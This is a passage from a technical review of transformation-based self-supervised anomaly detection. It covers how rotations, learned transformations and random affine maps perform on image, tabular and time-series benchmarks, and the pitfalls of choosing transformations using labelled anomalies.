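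If normal pictures look the same in all four rotations, the correct rotation gets a mean probability of 0.25. Training doesn't determine whether an anomaly gets more or less than that, so AUROC could fall on either side of 50%. Playing cards look the same upside down, so normal pictures of them get 0.5, and an anomaly can still stand out if the network confuses its upright and sideways versions. Merging the rotations that look alike into one class helps with the cards, because normal pictures can then score close to 1.

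### Flipped eights and threes

Golan and El-Yaniv used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to test the effect of symmetry. Each detector had to distinguish an unchanged digit from a transformed one.

| Normal digit | Anomaly | Transformation | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | Mirror flip | 64.6 |
| 3 | 8 | Mirror flip | 95.7 |
| 8 | 3 | Shift by 7 pixels | 91.9 |

The first and last rows use the same digits, so the 27.3-point difference comes from the transformation alone. The flip does slightly better than chance on "8"s, probably because many handwritten "8"s lean to one side.

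The flip worked very well with the digits swapped, because it is easy to see on a "3" and hard to see on an "8". Someone with only normal data can measure how well the network recognizes transformations of normal images, but has to guess how well it will recognize them on anomalies. That guess can be hard. A person can see a shift as easily on a "3" as on an "8", yet the detector that used shifts separated the two digits well.

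Golan and El-Yaniv also tried blurring, sharpening and gamma correction (a brightness adjustment) early in their work, but dropped all three because performance got worse. They suspect that such changes remove features the network needs, though they give no figures. They left the systematic choice of transformations to future work.

### Ranking transformations by OOD-ness

Tack and colleagues proposed a way to rank transformations using normal data alone. They train ordinary SimCLR on the normal pictures, then treat transformed normal pictures as anomalies. A transformation's OOD-ness (out-of-distribution-ness) is the detector's AUROC for separating these from untransformed pictures. A value of 50% means the detector separates the two no better than chance.

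The table shows the OOD-ness of six transformations on one-class CIFAR-10 and the result of using each as a shifting transformation. SimCLR without any of them scored 87.9%. Shuffling cuts the image into equal parts and rearranges them, cutout removes a patch, and the Sobel filter highlights edges.

| Transformation | OOD-ness (%) | Detection AUROC as a shifting transformation (%) |
|---|---|---|
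| Rotation | 85.2 | 94.3 |
| Shuffling | 83.8 | 90.7 |
| Cutout | 79.5 | 88.5 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 89.2 |
| Noise | 74.4 | 89.3 |
| Sobel filter | 69.2 | 88.3 |

The two transformations with the highest OOD-ness also gave the best detection results. OOD-ness was less informative about the other four, whose detection results all lie within one point of each other. It also doesn't predict the size of the gain, since rotation beat shuffling by 3.6 points in detection but by only 1.4 in OOD-ness.

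A high OOD-ness does not guarantee that a transformation is useful. Replacing every picture with random static would probably score close to 100%, but a network could learn to spot static without learning anything about the normal class. Tack and colleagues therefore look for transformations whose output is unlike normal data but still meaningful, which leaves part of the choice to human judgement.

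The measure was more useful on textures. Tack and colleagues used the Describable Textures Dataset as normal data and images from the Textile dataset as anomalies. Most textures have no upright orientation, and the OOD-ness of rotation was 50.6%, almost exactly chance, compared with 75.7% for Gaussian noise.

| Detector | AUROC on textures (%) |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.3 |
| CSI with rotation | 65.9 |
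| CSI with noise | 80.1 |

Rotation, the best choice on CIFAR-10, lowered the result on textures by 4.4 points, because pushing rotated copies away from the originals meant pushing normal textures away from other normal textures. Noise raised the result on textures by 9.8 points but had added only 1.4 on CIFAR-10, where its OOD-ness was almost the same. This is a single pair of datasets, but the symmetry argument predicts the failure of rotation. Measuring OOD-ness, which requires no labelled anomalies, would have shown that rotation was a poor choice for textures.

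### Pictures with no right way up

OOD-ness gives one number for a whole dataset, but a transformation may suit some normal images and not others. Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in CIFAR-10 by looking for rotation-agnostic images, which have no definite upright orientation.

When classifiers were trained to recognize four rotations, their accuracy at naming the rotations correlated with their AUROC as anomaly detectors. The correlation was above 0.9 for each class as training progressed, and also across the ten classes after training.

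These correlations don't show that better rotation prediction causes better detection. Any two quantities that improve during training will be correlated over time, and the comparison across classes has only ten points. The classes also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues note that rotation-agnostic images tend to show objects from far away or in odd postures, which could make them hard for any detector. The relationship also doesn't always hold outside this benchmark. It didn't in Sohn and colleagues' experiment on faces with glasses.

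Wang and colleagues labelled the CIFAR-10 training set by hand to find the share of rotation-agnostic images in each class. The next table shows these shares alongside the results of three detectors, including a version of CSI that treats rotation-agnostic images differently.

| Normal class | Rotation-agnostic (%) | Rotation prediction, AUROC (%) | CSI (%) | Adapted CSI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
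| Cats | 18.5 | 80.8 | 86.4 | 87.4 |
| Birds | 17.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| Aeroplanes | 15.3 | 78.3 | 89.9 | 90.6 |
| Frogs | 14.9 | 88.9 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
| Dogs | 8.5 | 89.0 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Deer | 7.8 | 89.4 | 93.9 | 94.5 |
| Trucks | 2.9 | 89.7 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| Horses | 2.5 | 95.1 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| Ships | 2.5 | 92.3 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| Cars | 0.9 | 94.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

A classifier that could only guess on rotation-agnostic images but got all the others right would have an accuracy of 1 − ¾a, where a is the share of rotation-agnostic images. That is 99.3% for cars and 86.1% for cats. Classes with more of these images tend to be harder for rotation prediction, with a correlation of about −0.83 in this table. However, frogs and aeroplanes have nearly the same share, and their results differ by more than ten points, so other factors also matter.

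A simple way to find rotation-agnostic images would be to train a rotation classifier and see where it is unsure. The trouble is that the network eventually memorises the training pictures, so someone has to stop it at the right moment. Wang and colleagues instead look for rotated copies that resemble unrotated pictures:

1. Train SimCLR on the normal pictures without using rotation, then freeze the network. The features of the unrotated training pictures form the reference set.
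2. Rotate each picture in a batch by all four angles, then shuffle the copies into groups of four. Each group contains different pictures at different angles.
3. Add one linear layer that gives every copy a score, and use the scores to sample one copy from each group.
4. Train this layer so that the features of the sampled copies have the same distribution as the reference set.

The shuffling in step 2 is essential because if each group held the four copies of a single picture, the layer could match the reference set perfectly by always selecting the unrotated copy.

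Step 4 measures the difference between the two distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy. With a similarity function k, its square is

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 mean k(x, y)

where x and x′ come from the sampled set and y and y′ from the reference set. It is near zero when pictures are as similar across the two sets as they are within each set.

After training, a rotated copy counts as normal if it scores at least as high as the unrotated picture. Judged by the hand labels, the method found 88.9% of the rotation-agnostic images on average, and 84.7% of the images it flagged were rotation-agnostic. The paper's table swaps these two averages, as its per-class figures show. An encoder trained with labels on ImageNet reached 95.5% and 93.5% on the same two measures.

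The adapted version of CSI pulls rotated copies that still look normal towards the original and no longer has to predict their rotation. Mean AUROC rose by half a point on CIFAR-10, from 89.6% to 90.5% on the twenty CIFAR-100 superclasses, and from 88.8% to 89.4% on cats and dogs.

The gains were larger on the rotation-agnostic images themselves. AUROC rose from 73.1% to 84.2% on rotation-agnostic aeroplanes, but only from 93.2% to 93.4% on other aeroplanes. On rotation-agnostic cats, it rose from 79.4% to 85.3%. These results are better evidence of causation than the correlations, because Wang and colleagues changed how the detector treats these images and detection improved.

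About a fifth of the test aeroplanes are rotation-agnostic, so an 11-point gain on them should have raised the whole class by more than two points if they and the rest were tested against the same anomalies. The class gained only 0.7 points, so the figures for the two groups probably use different sets of anomalies. The overall gain of half a point is the safer guide to what a user can expect.

The method also works for other transformations. On house numbers, it classified nearly half of the "0"s as upside down, as expected for a digit that looks the same either way. It is less helpful for industrial defects. On MVTec it reached 90.6%, while a detector trained to spot pasted patches reached 95.2%. For such cases, Wang and colleagues recommend a task designed for defects or a pretrained network.

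### Hand-picked transformations

Researchers often choose transformations by trying them on benchmarks, which contain labelled anomalies. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, argue that this makes self-supervised detectors look better than they are, because users with a real one-class problem have no labelled anomalies to guide the choice. GEOM is open to this criticism, since Golan and El-Yaniv dropped blurring and sharpening after seeing worse results.

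Yoo and colleagues tested how the choice of transformation affects detection on 420 tasks. In 360 of them, one class from an image dataset was normal and another was the anomaly. In the other 60, they made the anomalies by removing a patch from normal pictures, flipping them or inverting their colours. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a transformation classifier that uses the simple score.

| Transformation used in training | Missing patch, AUROC (%) | Flipped (%) | Inverted colours (%) | Other classes (%) |
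|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 79.7 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Flip | 63.9 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 78.0 |
| Colour inversion | 64.5 | 71.7 | 99.4 | 75.3 |
| GEOM's transformations | 76.0 | 94.4 | 88.1 | 86.3 |

For each kind of artificial anomaly, the best transformation to train with was the one that had produced it, which is unsurprising because the detector had in effect trained on the anomalies. More importantly, a poor match can leave a detector no better than chance, as happened when one trained with cutout had to spot flipped pictures or pictures from other classes.

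A poorly chosen transformation can also be worse than none. Yoo and colleagues compared a denoising autoencoder, which learns to undo a transformation, with an ordinary autoencoder. When the anomalies had missing patches, three of the thirteen transformations they tried improved detection and nine made it worse. The three that helped all change only part of the picture.

The strength of the transformation matters too. The missing patches in the anomalies were 19% of the picture's width on average. Training with patches of up to 40% of the width helped, patches of 50% made no clear difference, and patches of 60% or more were harmful.

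An average can also hide a change in which anomalies the detector misses. With aeroplanes as the normal class, Yoo and colleagues compared Deep SVDD with DeepSAD, a related detector that in this experiment also learned to push rotated aeroplanes away from the centre. DeepSAD did better on average and was better at detecting birds, frogs and deer, but it was worse at detecting cars and trucks, which had been the easiest anomalies for Deep SVDD. They suggest that cars and trucks were easy because their pictures show the ground, whereas training on rotated aeroplanes teaches the network to look for unusual objects against the sky.

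Researchers can fairly be accused of hand-picking when they choose a different transformation for each dataset after seeing the results. This criticism applies less to rotation, which gave the best results for both the denoising autoencoder and DeepSAD across the 360 tasks with real classes. Someone who expects anomalies to be other kinds of upright object can reasonably choose rotation in advance, but the benchmark results don't show that it will work on textures, scratches or aerial photographs.

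The problem also affects detectors that are not self-supervised. *Evaluating Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2025) compared 13 widely used algorithms on nearly 500 datasets and found that changing an algorithm's settings often affected performance more than switching to a different algorithm.

### Automatic selection without labelled anomalies

In *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2021) tried to automate the choice of transformations. They trained networks with one or two transformations from a set of seven, alongside ordinary classification. Rotation was the most effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30 but among the least effective on CIFAR-100, where sharpening and colour changes did better.

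The method first searches the 2⁷ = 128 possible subsets of the seven transformations with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next. It then uses gradient descent to adjust the weight of each chosen transformation in the training loss. Both steps minimise the loss for classifying held-out normal pictures, so neither needs anomalies. The resulting detectors beat the best earlier ones by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, 4.4 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on ImageNet-30, averaged over several sets of anomalies.

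This criterion needs class labels, so it can't be used when all the normal pictures belong to one class, such as cars. It also assumes that transformations which help classification help detection too. In CSI, however, adding rotation greatly improved detection but slightly lowered classification accuracy. The weak result for rotation on CIFAR-100 also doesn't carry over to one-class detection, where CSI did well with it.

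Other methods use unlabelled data that contain some anomalies. In *DSV*, Yoo et al. propose a loss that compares trained detectors by estimating how well each detector's transformation matches the anomalies in the test data. They report that it beat a wide range of alternatives on 21 tasks. However, this approach requires training every candidate detector, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of settings.

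Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, avoid this by tuning the transformation during training. Their method, ST-SSAD, trains a network to separate normal pictures from transformed copies and then checks the copies against an unlabelled validation set. If z is the feature vector of a validation picture, the loss is the average over that set of

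½ (‖z − μ_normal‖ + ‖z − μ_transformed‖)

where the two μ's are the average features of the normal training pictures and of their transformed copies. Normal validation pictures should already lie close to μ_normal. The loss therefore falls mainly when the transformed copies move closer to the anomalies in the validation set. ST-SSAD rescales the features first so that the network can't reduce the loss by shrinking them all.

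After each update of the network, the method slightly adjusts the transformation's settings to lower this loss. It can tune the angle of a rotation, or the size, shape and angle of a soft dark patch. In a test with 25 kinds of artificial patch on pictures of carpet, it came close to the true sizes and shapes and separated the anomalies from the normal pictures perfectly every time.

Results on real anomalies were mixed. The table compares ST-SSAD with the same transformation at settings drawn at random throughout training.

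| Anomalies | Tasks | Random settings, mean AUROC (%) | ST-SSAD, mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other digits in house numbers (rotation) | 18 | 71.4 | 80.6 |
| Industrial defects (dark patch) | 23 | 68.4 | 72.2 |

The gain on digits is clear, but the gain on defects is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The worst result was for metal contamination on carpet, where ST-SSAD scored 7.6%, so it ranked nearly every defect as more normal than the undamaged carpet. Deep SVDD scored 73.9% on the same task. Tuning a transformation doesn't help if no setting of it resembles the anomaly, and Yoo and colleagues attribute some of the other failures to the limits of the patch. Oil stains on tiles, for example, are brighter than the background, but the patch can only darken a picture.

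ST-SSAD needs a validation set that already contains anomalies, and in these experiments each set contained only one kind. A factory with a backlog of uninspected parts may have such data. But tuning the detector to earlier anomalies could make it miss a new kind, much as training on rotated aeroplanes made DeepSAD worse at detecting trucks.

With ST-SSAD, someone still has to choose the type of transformation, such as a rotation or a patch. *TSA on AutoPilot* (Deforce, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-tuning method for time series that selects both the type and its settings.

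### Changing features instead of pictures

In *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation*, Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues (2025) propose giving up geometric transformations. They argue that rotation works on the standard benchmarks because people rarely photograph cars or animals upside down. But spacecraft appear at all angles, so a rotated picture of one is still normal.

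Their detector, PLUME, runs each picture through a frozen network that someone else has already trained on ImageNet. A second network then produces two vectors, α and β, for each normal feature vector x and uses them to create an artificial anomaly:

x̃ = (I + αβᵀ)x = x + (β·x)α

I is the identity matrix, so the formula moves x in the direction of α by an amount that depends on β·x. A penalty keeps β close to zero, which keeps the change small. A small classifier learns to separate the original features from the changed ones, while a contrastive loss pulls the normal features together. Only the frozen network and the classifier are needed at test time.

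PLUME averaged 84.5% on one-class CIFAR-10, compared with 75.1% for PLAD, an earlier detector that makes similar changes to the pixels. With ten types of satellite as normal and space debris as the anomaly, PLUME reached 77% and PLAD 69%.

These figures make the case against rotation look stronger than it is. Hermary and colleagues left rotation-based detectors out of their main comparison because those detectors exploit the bias, and they did not test GEOM or CSI on the spacecraft, where the symmetry argument implies both would do poorly. On CIFAR-10, where the bias exists, PLUME scored lower than GEOM (86.0%) and far lower than CSI (94.3%), even though it started from a network trained on ImageNet.

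Hermary and colleagues report PLUME's best AUROC at any point in training, and on CIFAR-10 they chose the best penalty weight separately for each class. Both choices require labelled anomalies. With the same weight for every class, the mean AUROC was 83.4%, so choosing it per class made little difference.

PLUME is therefore worth trying when the normal data have no natural orientation, but it is a poor substitute for rotation when they do.

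### A selection procedure

For someone with only normal data, the following steps are a reasonable way to choose:

1. **Decide what the anomalies might look like.** Rotations and shifts are a sensible starting point for whole objects of a different kind. Small defects call for changes to part of the picture.
2. **Look at transformed normal pictures.** Drop any transformation that usually leaves them looking normal. If two transformations give the same result, merge them into one class.
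3. **Train a transformation classifier and test it on held-out normal pictures.** With k equally common transformations, an accuracy near 1/k means that the task is close to useless for this class. If accuracy is nearly perfect after very little training, check for giveaways such as blank strips at the edges.
4. **Measure OOD-ness if the detector is contrastive.** Reject transformations close to 50%. Among the rest, treat small differences as ties.
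5. **Check for a minority of pictures that the transformation doesn't change.** If there are many, stop treating their transformed copies as different from the originals. If there are only a few, as with cars, the extra work is unlikely to pay off.
6. **Fix the choice before looking at any labelled anomalies.** If some are available, keep them for a final test, and report the result for every transformation tried.

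If no transformation passes steps 2 and 3, using a detector that works on pretrained features is better than training the network on an impossible task.

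## Tables, time series and text

Rotation has no obvious equivalent for tables. A row in a hospital's table might hold a patient's age, heart rate and weight. Those columns could come in any order, so there is nothing to rotate. A transformation detector for tables needs transformations that make sense for an unordered list of numbers.

### Random affine maps

GOAD's answer is to use affine maps with random weights:

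T(x, m) = Wₘx + bₘ

Here x is a row with L numbers, Wₘ is a matrix with r rows and L columns, and bₘ is a list of r constants. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of all the columns, plus a constant. GOAD draws the weights from a normal distribution and treats each map as one transformation. The rest of the method works as it does for images.

Flips, shifts and quarter-turns are special cases of this formula. Suppose an image has four pixels, p and q in the top row and r and s below them, written as (p, q, r, s). A clockwise quarter-turn gives (r, p, s, q). Its matrix has a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. The first row is (0, 0, 1, 0), which picks out r, and the second is (1, 0, 0, 0), which picks out p. A mirror flip, which gives (q, p, s, r), also has a matrix of this kind. So does a shift, but filling the gap with a reflection repeats some pixels and drops others. In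 all these cases, the constants in b are zero.

To see how random maps can reveal an anomaly, suppose the normal rows have two columns and all lie near (1, 2). Map A adds the columns, which gives about 3, and map B subtracts the second from the first, which gives about −1. The network can easily distinguish these outputs. For the anomaly (2, 1), map A still gives 3, but map B gives 1, which is halfway between the two usual outputs, so the network can't identify which map was used. The anomaly (3, 4) is harder to catch. Map B gives −1 as usual, and map A gives 7, which is still closer to 3 than to −1. A third map that copies the first column would catch it, because the output would be 3, which the network associates with map A. More maps therefore give more chances to catch an anomaly.

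Bergman and Hoshen report that random maps did badly on images, but give no figures. They attribute this to the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. This works when neighbouring pixels are related, but a random matrix mixes pixels from everywhere, so neighbouring numbers in its output are unrelated. A fully connected network suits random maps because it has a separate weight for every input and loses nothing when the order of the inputs changes.

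### GOAD's results on tables

Bergman and Hoshen tested GOAD on two small medical datasets and two large network traffic datasets. They trained on half of the normal rows and tested on the other half plus all the anomalies. They set the offset b to zero in every transformation.

| Dataset | Columns | Number of maps | Outputs per map (r) | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 274 | 256 | 32 | 1 |
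| Thyroid | 6 | 256 | 32 | 1 |
| KDD | 41 | 64 | 128 | 25 |
| KDD-Rev | 41 | 256 | 64 | 25 |

The strongest competing method in their tests was a feature-bagging autoencoder, which averages the reconstruction errors of several autoencoders, each using a random selection of the columns. In *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images*, Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues (2021) added more detectors to the comparison, including their own NeuTraL AD, which learns its transformations. The last three rows of the next table come from their paper.

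| Detector | Arrhythmia, F1 (%) | Thyroid (%) | KDD (%) | KDD-Rev (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 45.8 | 38.9 | 79.5 | 83.2 |
| Feature-bagging autoencoder | 51.5 | 75.0 | 92.7 | 95.9 |
| GOAD | 52.0 | 74.5 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| Isolation forest | 57.4 | 46.9 | 90.7 | 90.6 |
| Deep SVDD | 53.9 | 70.8 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| NeuTraL AD | 60.3 | 76.8 | 99.3 | 99.1 |

GOAD clearly beat the autoencoders on network traffic and tied with them on the medical data, where the half-point gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. Its results look less impressive beside the later rows. Deep SVDD, which uses no transformations, did better than GOAD on Arrhythmia and KDD and worse on the other two. An isolation forest beat both on Arrhythmia.

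The F1 scores depend on knowing how many anomalies the test set contains, which a user wouldn't know. If it contained 66, the researchers flagged the 66 rows with the highest anomaly scores. Every false alarm then means one missed anomaly, so F1 equals the share of flagged rows that are real anomalies. For Arrhythmia, GOAD's 52.0% means that about 34 of the 66 flagged patients were real anomalies, while flagging 66 patients at random would find about 17. A user has to guess the threshold and will usually do worse.

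The labels can also be misleading. KDD's records come from a simulation of a US Air Force network, and about 80% of them are attacks. The standard protocol treats the larger group as normal, so attacks are the normal class. KDD-Rev treats attacks as the anomalies, which makes it a better test of intrusion detection. In Arrhythmia, only the eight smallest diagnostic classes count as anomalies, so many of the "normal" patients have a heart condition.

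On KDD-Rev, GOAD did poorly with fewer than 16 maps and was stable with 16 or more. On the medical datasets, adding maps kept reducing the variation between runs. This variation was large enough that Bergman and Hoshen repeated those experiments 500 times. A linear classifier worked best on these datasets, and deeper networks overfitted. Training for a single pass also gave the best results. If the researchers judged this by the test scores, it is another choice that a user with only normal data could not have made.

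A linear classifier learns nothing in GOAD if the columns are standardised, a common first step, and b is set to zero. With b at zero, the average output of map m is Wₘμ, where μ is the average normal row. Standardising makes μ zero, so every map has the same average output, and the classifier's cross-entropy loss is lowest when it gives every map the same probability. On standardised data, GOAD therefore needs a non-linear layer or non-zero constants in b. Very large constants would cause a different problem, because they would let the classifier identify the map for any row, normal or not.

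### Learning the transformations

NeuTraL AD replaces the random maps with small neural networks and trains them together with an encoder f. Each network Tₖ turns the row x into an altered copy xₖ by outputting a completely new row, adding a learned term to x, or multiplying each entry of x by a number between 0 and 1, which works like a mask.

With K transformations, the loss for one row is

loss(x) = −Σₖ log [ h(xₖ, x) / (h(xₖ, x) + Σₗ h(xₖ, xₗ)) ]

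where the inner sum runs over all the copies except xₖ, and

h(a, b) = exp(sim(f(a), f(b))/τ)

As in SimCLR, sim is cosine similarity and τ is the temperature. The loss is low when each copy resembles the original row more than it resembles the other copies.

GEOM and GOAD need a fixed list of transformation classes. NeuTraL AD instead matches each transformed copy of a row to the original row, so it has no classes to predict. Its loss, unlike SimCLR's, doesn't use other rows, so the same formula can serve as the anomaly score for a single new row.

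Suppose there are three transformations and τ = 0.5. If each copy of a normal row has a similarity of 0.6 to the original and 0.1 to each of the other copies, the score is 1.65. If the copies of an anomaly have a similarity of 0.4 to the original and 0.5 to each other, the score is 3.71.

Qiu and colleagues explain why the older losses don't work for learning transformations. A transformation classifier gets a nearly perfect loss if each Tₖ ignores the row and outputs a fixed code for the number k. SimCLR's loss has the opposite weakness, because it is easy to match views that are exact copies of the original. Either solution makes the detector useless. Qiu and colleagues prove that neither minimises NeuTraL AD's loss. In the example above, three exact copies would score 3 × log 3, or 3.30, which is twice the normal row's score.

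NeuTraL AD beat GOAD on all four tabular datasets with only 11 transformations, although the margin was under one point on KDD and KDD-Rev. Its results were unstable with four or fewer transformations and levelled off at around ten. At that point, the choice between the three designs made little difference.

### Time series and audio

A time series has an order, so transformations can be designed by hand, but it is often unclear which to use. Qiu and colleagues compared learned, random and hand-designed transformations on whole recordings. One dataset has 8,800 recordings of spoken Arabic digits. In another, a sensor recorded the movements of healthy volunteers as they walked, ran, sawed wood or imitated an epileptic seizure. A third contains smartwatch recordings of badminton and squash. The table also includes the local outlier factor (LOF), an older method that flags a point if its surroundings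 are emptier than those of its nearest neighbours.

| Recordings | Normal classes | LOF, AUROC (%) | GOAD (%) | Hand-designed (%) | NeuTraL AD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 1 of 10 | 98.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| Spoken digits | 9 of 10 | 93.1 | 70.5 | 74.8 | 85.1 |
| Seizure imitation | 1 of 4 | 56.1 | 76.7 | 80.4 | 92.6 |
| Seizure imitation | 3 of 4 | 54.7 | 62.7 | 69.8 | 80.5 |
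| Racket sports | 1 of 4 | 57.4 | 79.9 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| Racket sports | 3 of 4 | 59.4 | 68.2 | 81.6 | 80.0 |

Learned transformations clearly improved results on the seizure data. The paper's table shows a gain of seven points over the best rival, which scored 85.8%, though the introduction gives the gain as ten. On the racket sports data, hand-designed transformations did slightly better. All the transformation detectors got worse when the normal data covered several classes. With nine digits as normal, LOF, which doesn't train a network, beat NeuTraL AD by eight points.

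Two details of the comparison favour NeuTraL AD. The researchers chose between NeuTraL AD's three designs using 10% of the test set, which requires labelled anomalies. For fairness, they also gave every transformation detector 12 transformations, but GOAD needed more than 12 to become reliable on KDD-Rev, so it might have done better with a larger number. Even so, random maps are a strange choice for time series because they destroy the order of the values.

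The learned masks are at least partly interpretable. On the spoken digits, some blanked out whole frequency bands for part of the recording, and one kept mainly the middle frequencies in the first half.

### Text

Text also has an order, and the usual self-supervised task is to predict a hidden word from the rest or to predict the next word. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023), in *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection*, cite earlier work in which they trained a language model further on normal text and used its loss as the anomaly score. This is close to GEOM's approach, except that the model predicts a hidden word instead of a rotation.

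Another option is to convert each text into a list of numbers with a language model and treat the result as a table. The Amazon dataset in ADBench, a widely used collection of test problems, does this with product reviews. In *From Zero to Hero* (2026), GOAD reached an AUROC of 56.1% on it, compared with 60.6% for k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which scores a row by its distance to the closest training rows. The 12 detectors compared all scored between 51% and 62%, so the dataset is hard for every method tested. Learning the transformations doesn't seem to help, since *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport* (2026) lists NeuTraL AD at 0.519 on the same dataset and GOAD at 0.558. A transformation detector can no longer use the order of the words once a text has become an unordered list of numbers.

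### Why these tasks may not help on tables

Mai and colleagues tested whether self-supervised tasks produce better features than a table's original columns. They trained networks on 26 datasets using nine tasks, including identifying which rotation or column shuffle had been applied, identifying masked columns, and several forms of contrastive learning. They then discarded the output layer and ran five standard detectors on both the learned features and the original columns.

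No task beat k-NN on the original columns, even though the comparison favoured the networks by using the architecture and loss that had given the best results for each task. Tasks that involved identifying a transformation did better than contrastive learning.

Mai and colleagues did not test GOAD directly. Their rotation task used distance-preserving matrices instead of arbitrary affine maps, and they used the detectors' scores in place of GOAD's own. But they were following up a 2022 study by Reiss and colleagues that ran GOAD as designed, and k-NN on the original data won there too.

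They suspect that the networks add irrelevant features that distort distances. Their main example is HTTP, a dataset of network connections with only three columns. On the original columns, the median AUROC across detectors was 99.7%. On features from the rotation task, k-NN fell to 71.8%, while the isolation forest and the one-class SVM stayed at around 99%. A simple classifier trained with labels could also separate attacks from normal connections, so the features still contained the information. k-NN couldn't use it because it adds up the differences over all the features. When a neural network expands three columns into more than a hundred, irrelevant differences can outweigh the useful ones.

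To check this, they removed the directions in which the normal features varied most. For every detector, dropping the top 10% of these directions produced most of the improvement. This supports the explanation, although a detector that used only the remaining directions still did worse than k-NN on the original columns.

Their broader argument is that a table's columns are already a compact description, whereas a single pixel usually carries little information, so a network helps less with tables. That seems plausible for these datasets, many of which have normal and anomalous rows that a linear boundary can separate almost perfectly. It is less certain for tables in general, because the datasets are mostly small, their columns were already cleaned and selected, and the researchers took features from only one layer of each network.

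Experiments with artificial anomalies also revealed exceptions. Contrastive learning worked better than using the original columns when the anomalies lay close to normal data. Predicting which rotation or mask had been applied did better when each column looked normal but the relationship between columns was wrong, such as a plausible height paired with a plausible weight that doesn't fit it. This makes sense because a rotation mixes the columns, so the network has to learn how they relate to recognise it. No task helped when the anomalies were widely scattered.

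### GOAD in recent comparisons

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent comparison in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, testing 45 detectors on 47 ADBench datasets and training each detector five times per dataset. Their detector, TCCM, trains a network to output −x for every normal row x, then scores a new row by the length of the vector x + output. It had the best average rank by AUROC, 5.7 out of 45.

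A statistical test showed no significant difference between TCCM and nine other detectors. GOAD was not one of the nine, but some much older methods were, such as an ordinary autoencoder and a kernel density estimate. The nine also included one self-supervised detector, ICL, which splits each row into two parts and learns to match them, so the result is not evidence against self-supervision in general.

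Li and colleagues ran GOAD and every other rival to TCCM with the default settings from its published code. But they chose TCCM's number of training passes separately for each dataset, from 1 to 5,000, using a method that needs no labelled anomalies. They criticise GOAD because its number of maps needs tuning for each dataset, yet they left that number at its default. Tuning would probably have improved GOAD's result. The result may still reflect how GOAD performs in practice, since someone with only normal data has little to tune with.

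The training protocol can matter as much as the detector. In the main comparison, k-NN had an average AUROC rank of 26.4. When Li and colleagues trained it only on normal rows, as in one-class detection, its rank improved to 9.2.

GOAD also does badly in the two comparisons from 2026. In *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport*, it has the lowest average of 16 detectors, at 0.661. NeuTraL AD averages 0.774, only slightly above k-NN at 0.766, and the best existing detector, DRL, averages 0.852. In *From Zero to Hero*, GOAD's AUROC on Backdoor, a dataset of network attacks, is 52.9%, with a spread of 14.5 points between runs, while k-NN's is 93.8%.

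However, the two papers report very different scores for GOAD on some datasets. On Breastw, a set of breast cancer records, GOAD scores 0.733 in the first paper and 98.8% in the second. On Annthyroid, it scores 0.601 and 81.0%. If both papers report AUROC, as their closely matching figures for Amazon reviews suggest, differences in settings or data preparation changed GOAD's score by more than 20 points on each dataset. That makes its exact rank unreliable, but k-NN scored higher than GOAD on both datasets in both papers.

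k-NN on standardised columns is therefore the first method to try on a new table. GOAD or NeuTraL AD is most worth adding if the anomalies are likely to break relationships between columns even though each column looks normal on its own.

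## Anomalies the detectors miss and normal inputs they reject

On images, transformation detectors fail in more predictable ways than they do on tables. A rotation detector accepts a picture if the network can name its rotations. It therefore tends to miss anomalies with an obvious upright orientation and to reject normal pictures without one. A user can look for most of these errors without any labelled anomalies. (Deliberate attacks are a separate problem.)

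### An upright truck passes as a car

A car detector that gives trucks nearly the same scores as cars has probably learned a shortcut that also works on trucks, such as identifying the rotation from the position of the sky. Once this shortcut works for most car images, the loss is low and further training teaches the network little about the shape of a car.

For example, suppose the sky makes the correct rotation e⁵ (about 148) times as probable as each wrong one, and the shape of a car adds a further factor of e³ (about 20). With four rotations, the invented numbers work out as follows:

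| Picture | Cues the network can use | Probability of the correct rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Car on an open road | Sky and shape | 0.999 |
| Truck on an open road | Sky | 0.980 |
| Car in a garage | Shape | 0.870 |

The detector scores the truck as more normal than the car in the garage. It would accept the truck and reject the car, and both errors have the same cause.

Scoring the network's features by density, instead of using its rotation probabilities, can improve detection substantially. In tests by Sohn and colleagues, this raised AUROC from 91.2% to 96.7% with cars as the normal class and from 86.0% to 93.0% with trucks, but by only 1.1 points with aeroplanes. These figures average over nine kinds of anomaly, so they don't show how many trucks were accepted as cars.

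Covering the object with a plain rectangle in some held-out normal pictures can reveal the shortcut. If the network still predicts their rotations correctly, the background is enough to do so. This test can't reveal cues on the object itself that normal and anomalous objects share, such as wheels, so it is also worth scoring some public pictures of trucks and buses.

Cropping the pictures closely around the object removes most of the sky. If that isn't enough, the density score is the easiest change to try because it needs no retraining. Contrastive training takes more work, but it rewards features other than orientation.

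### Scenes pass as normal objects

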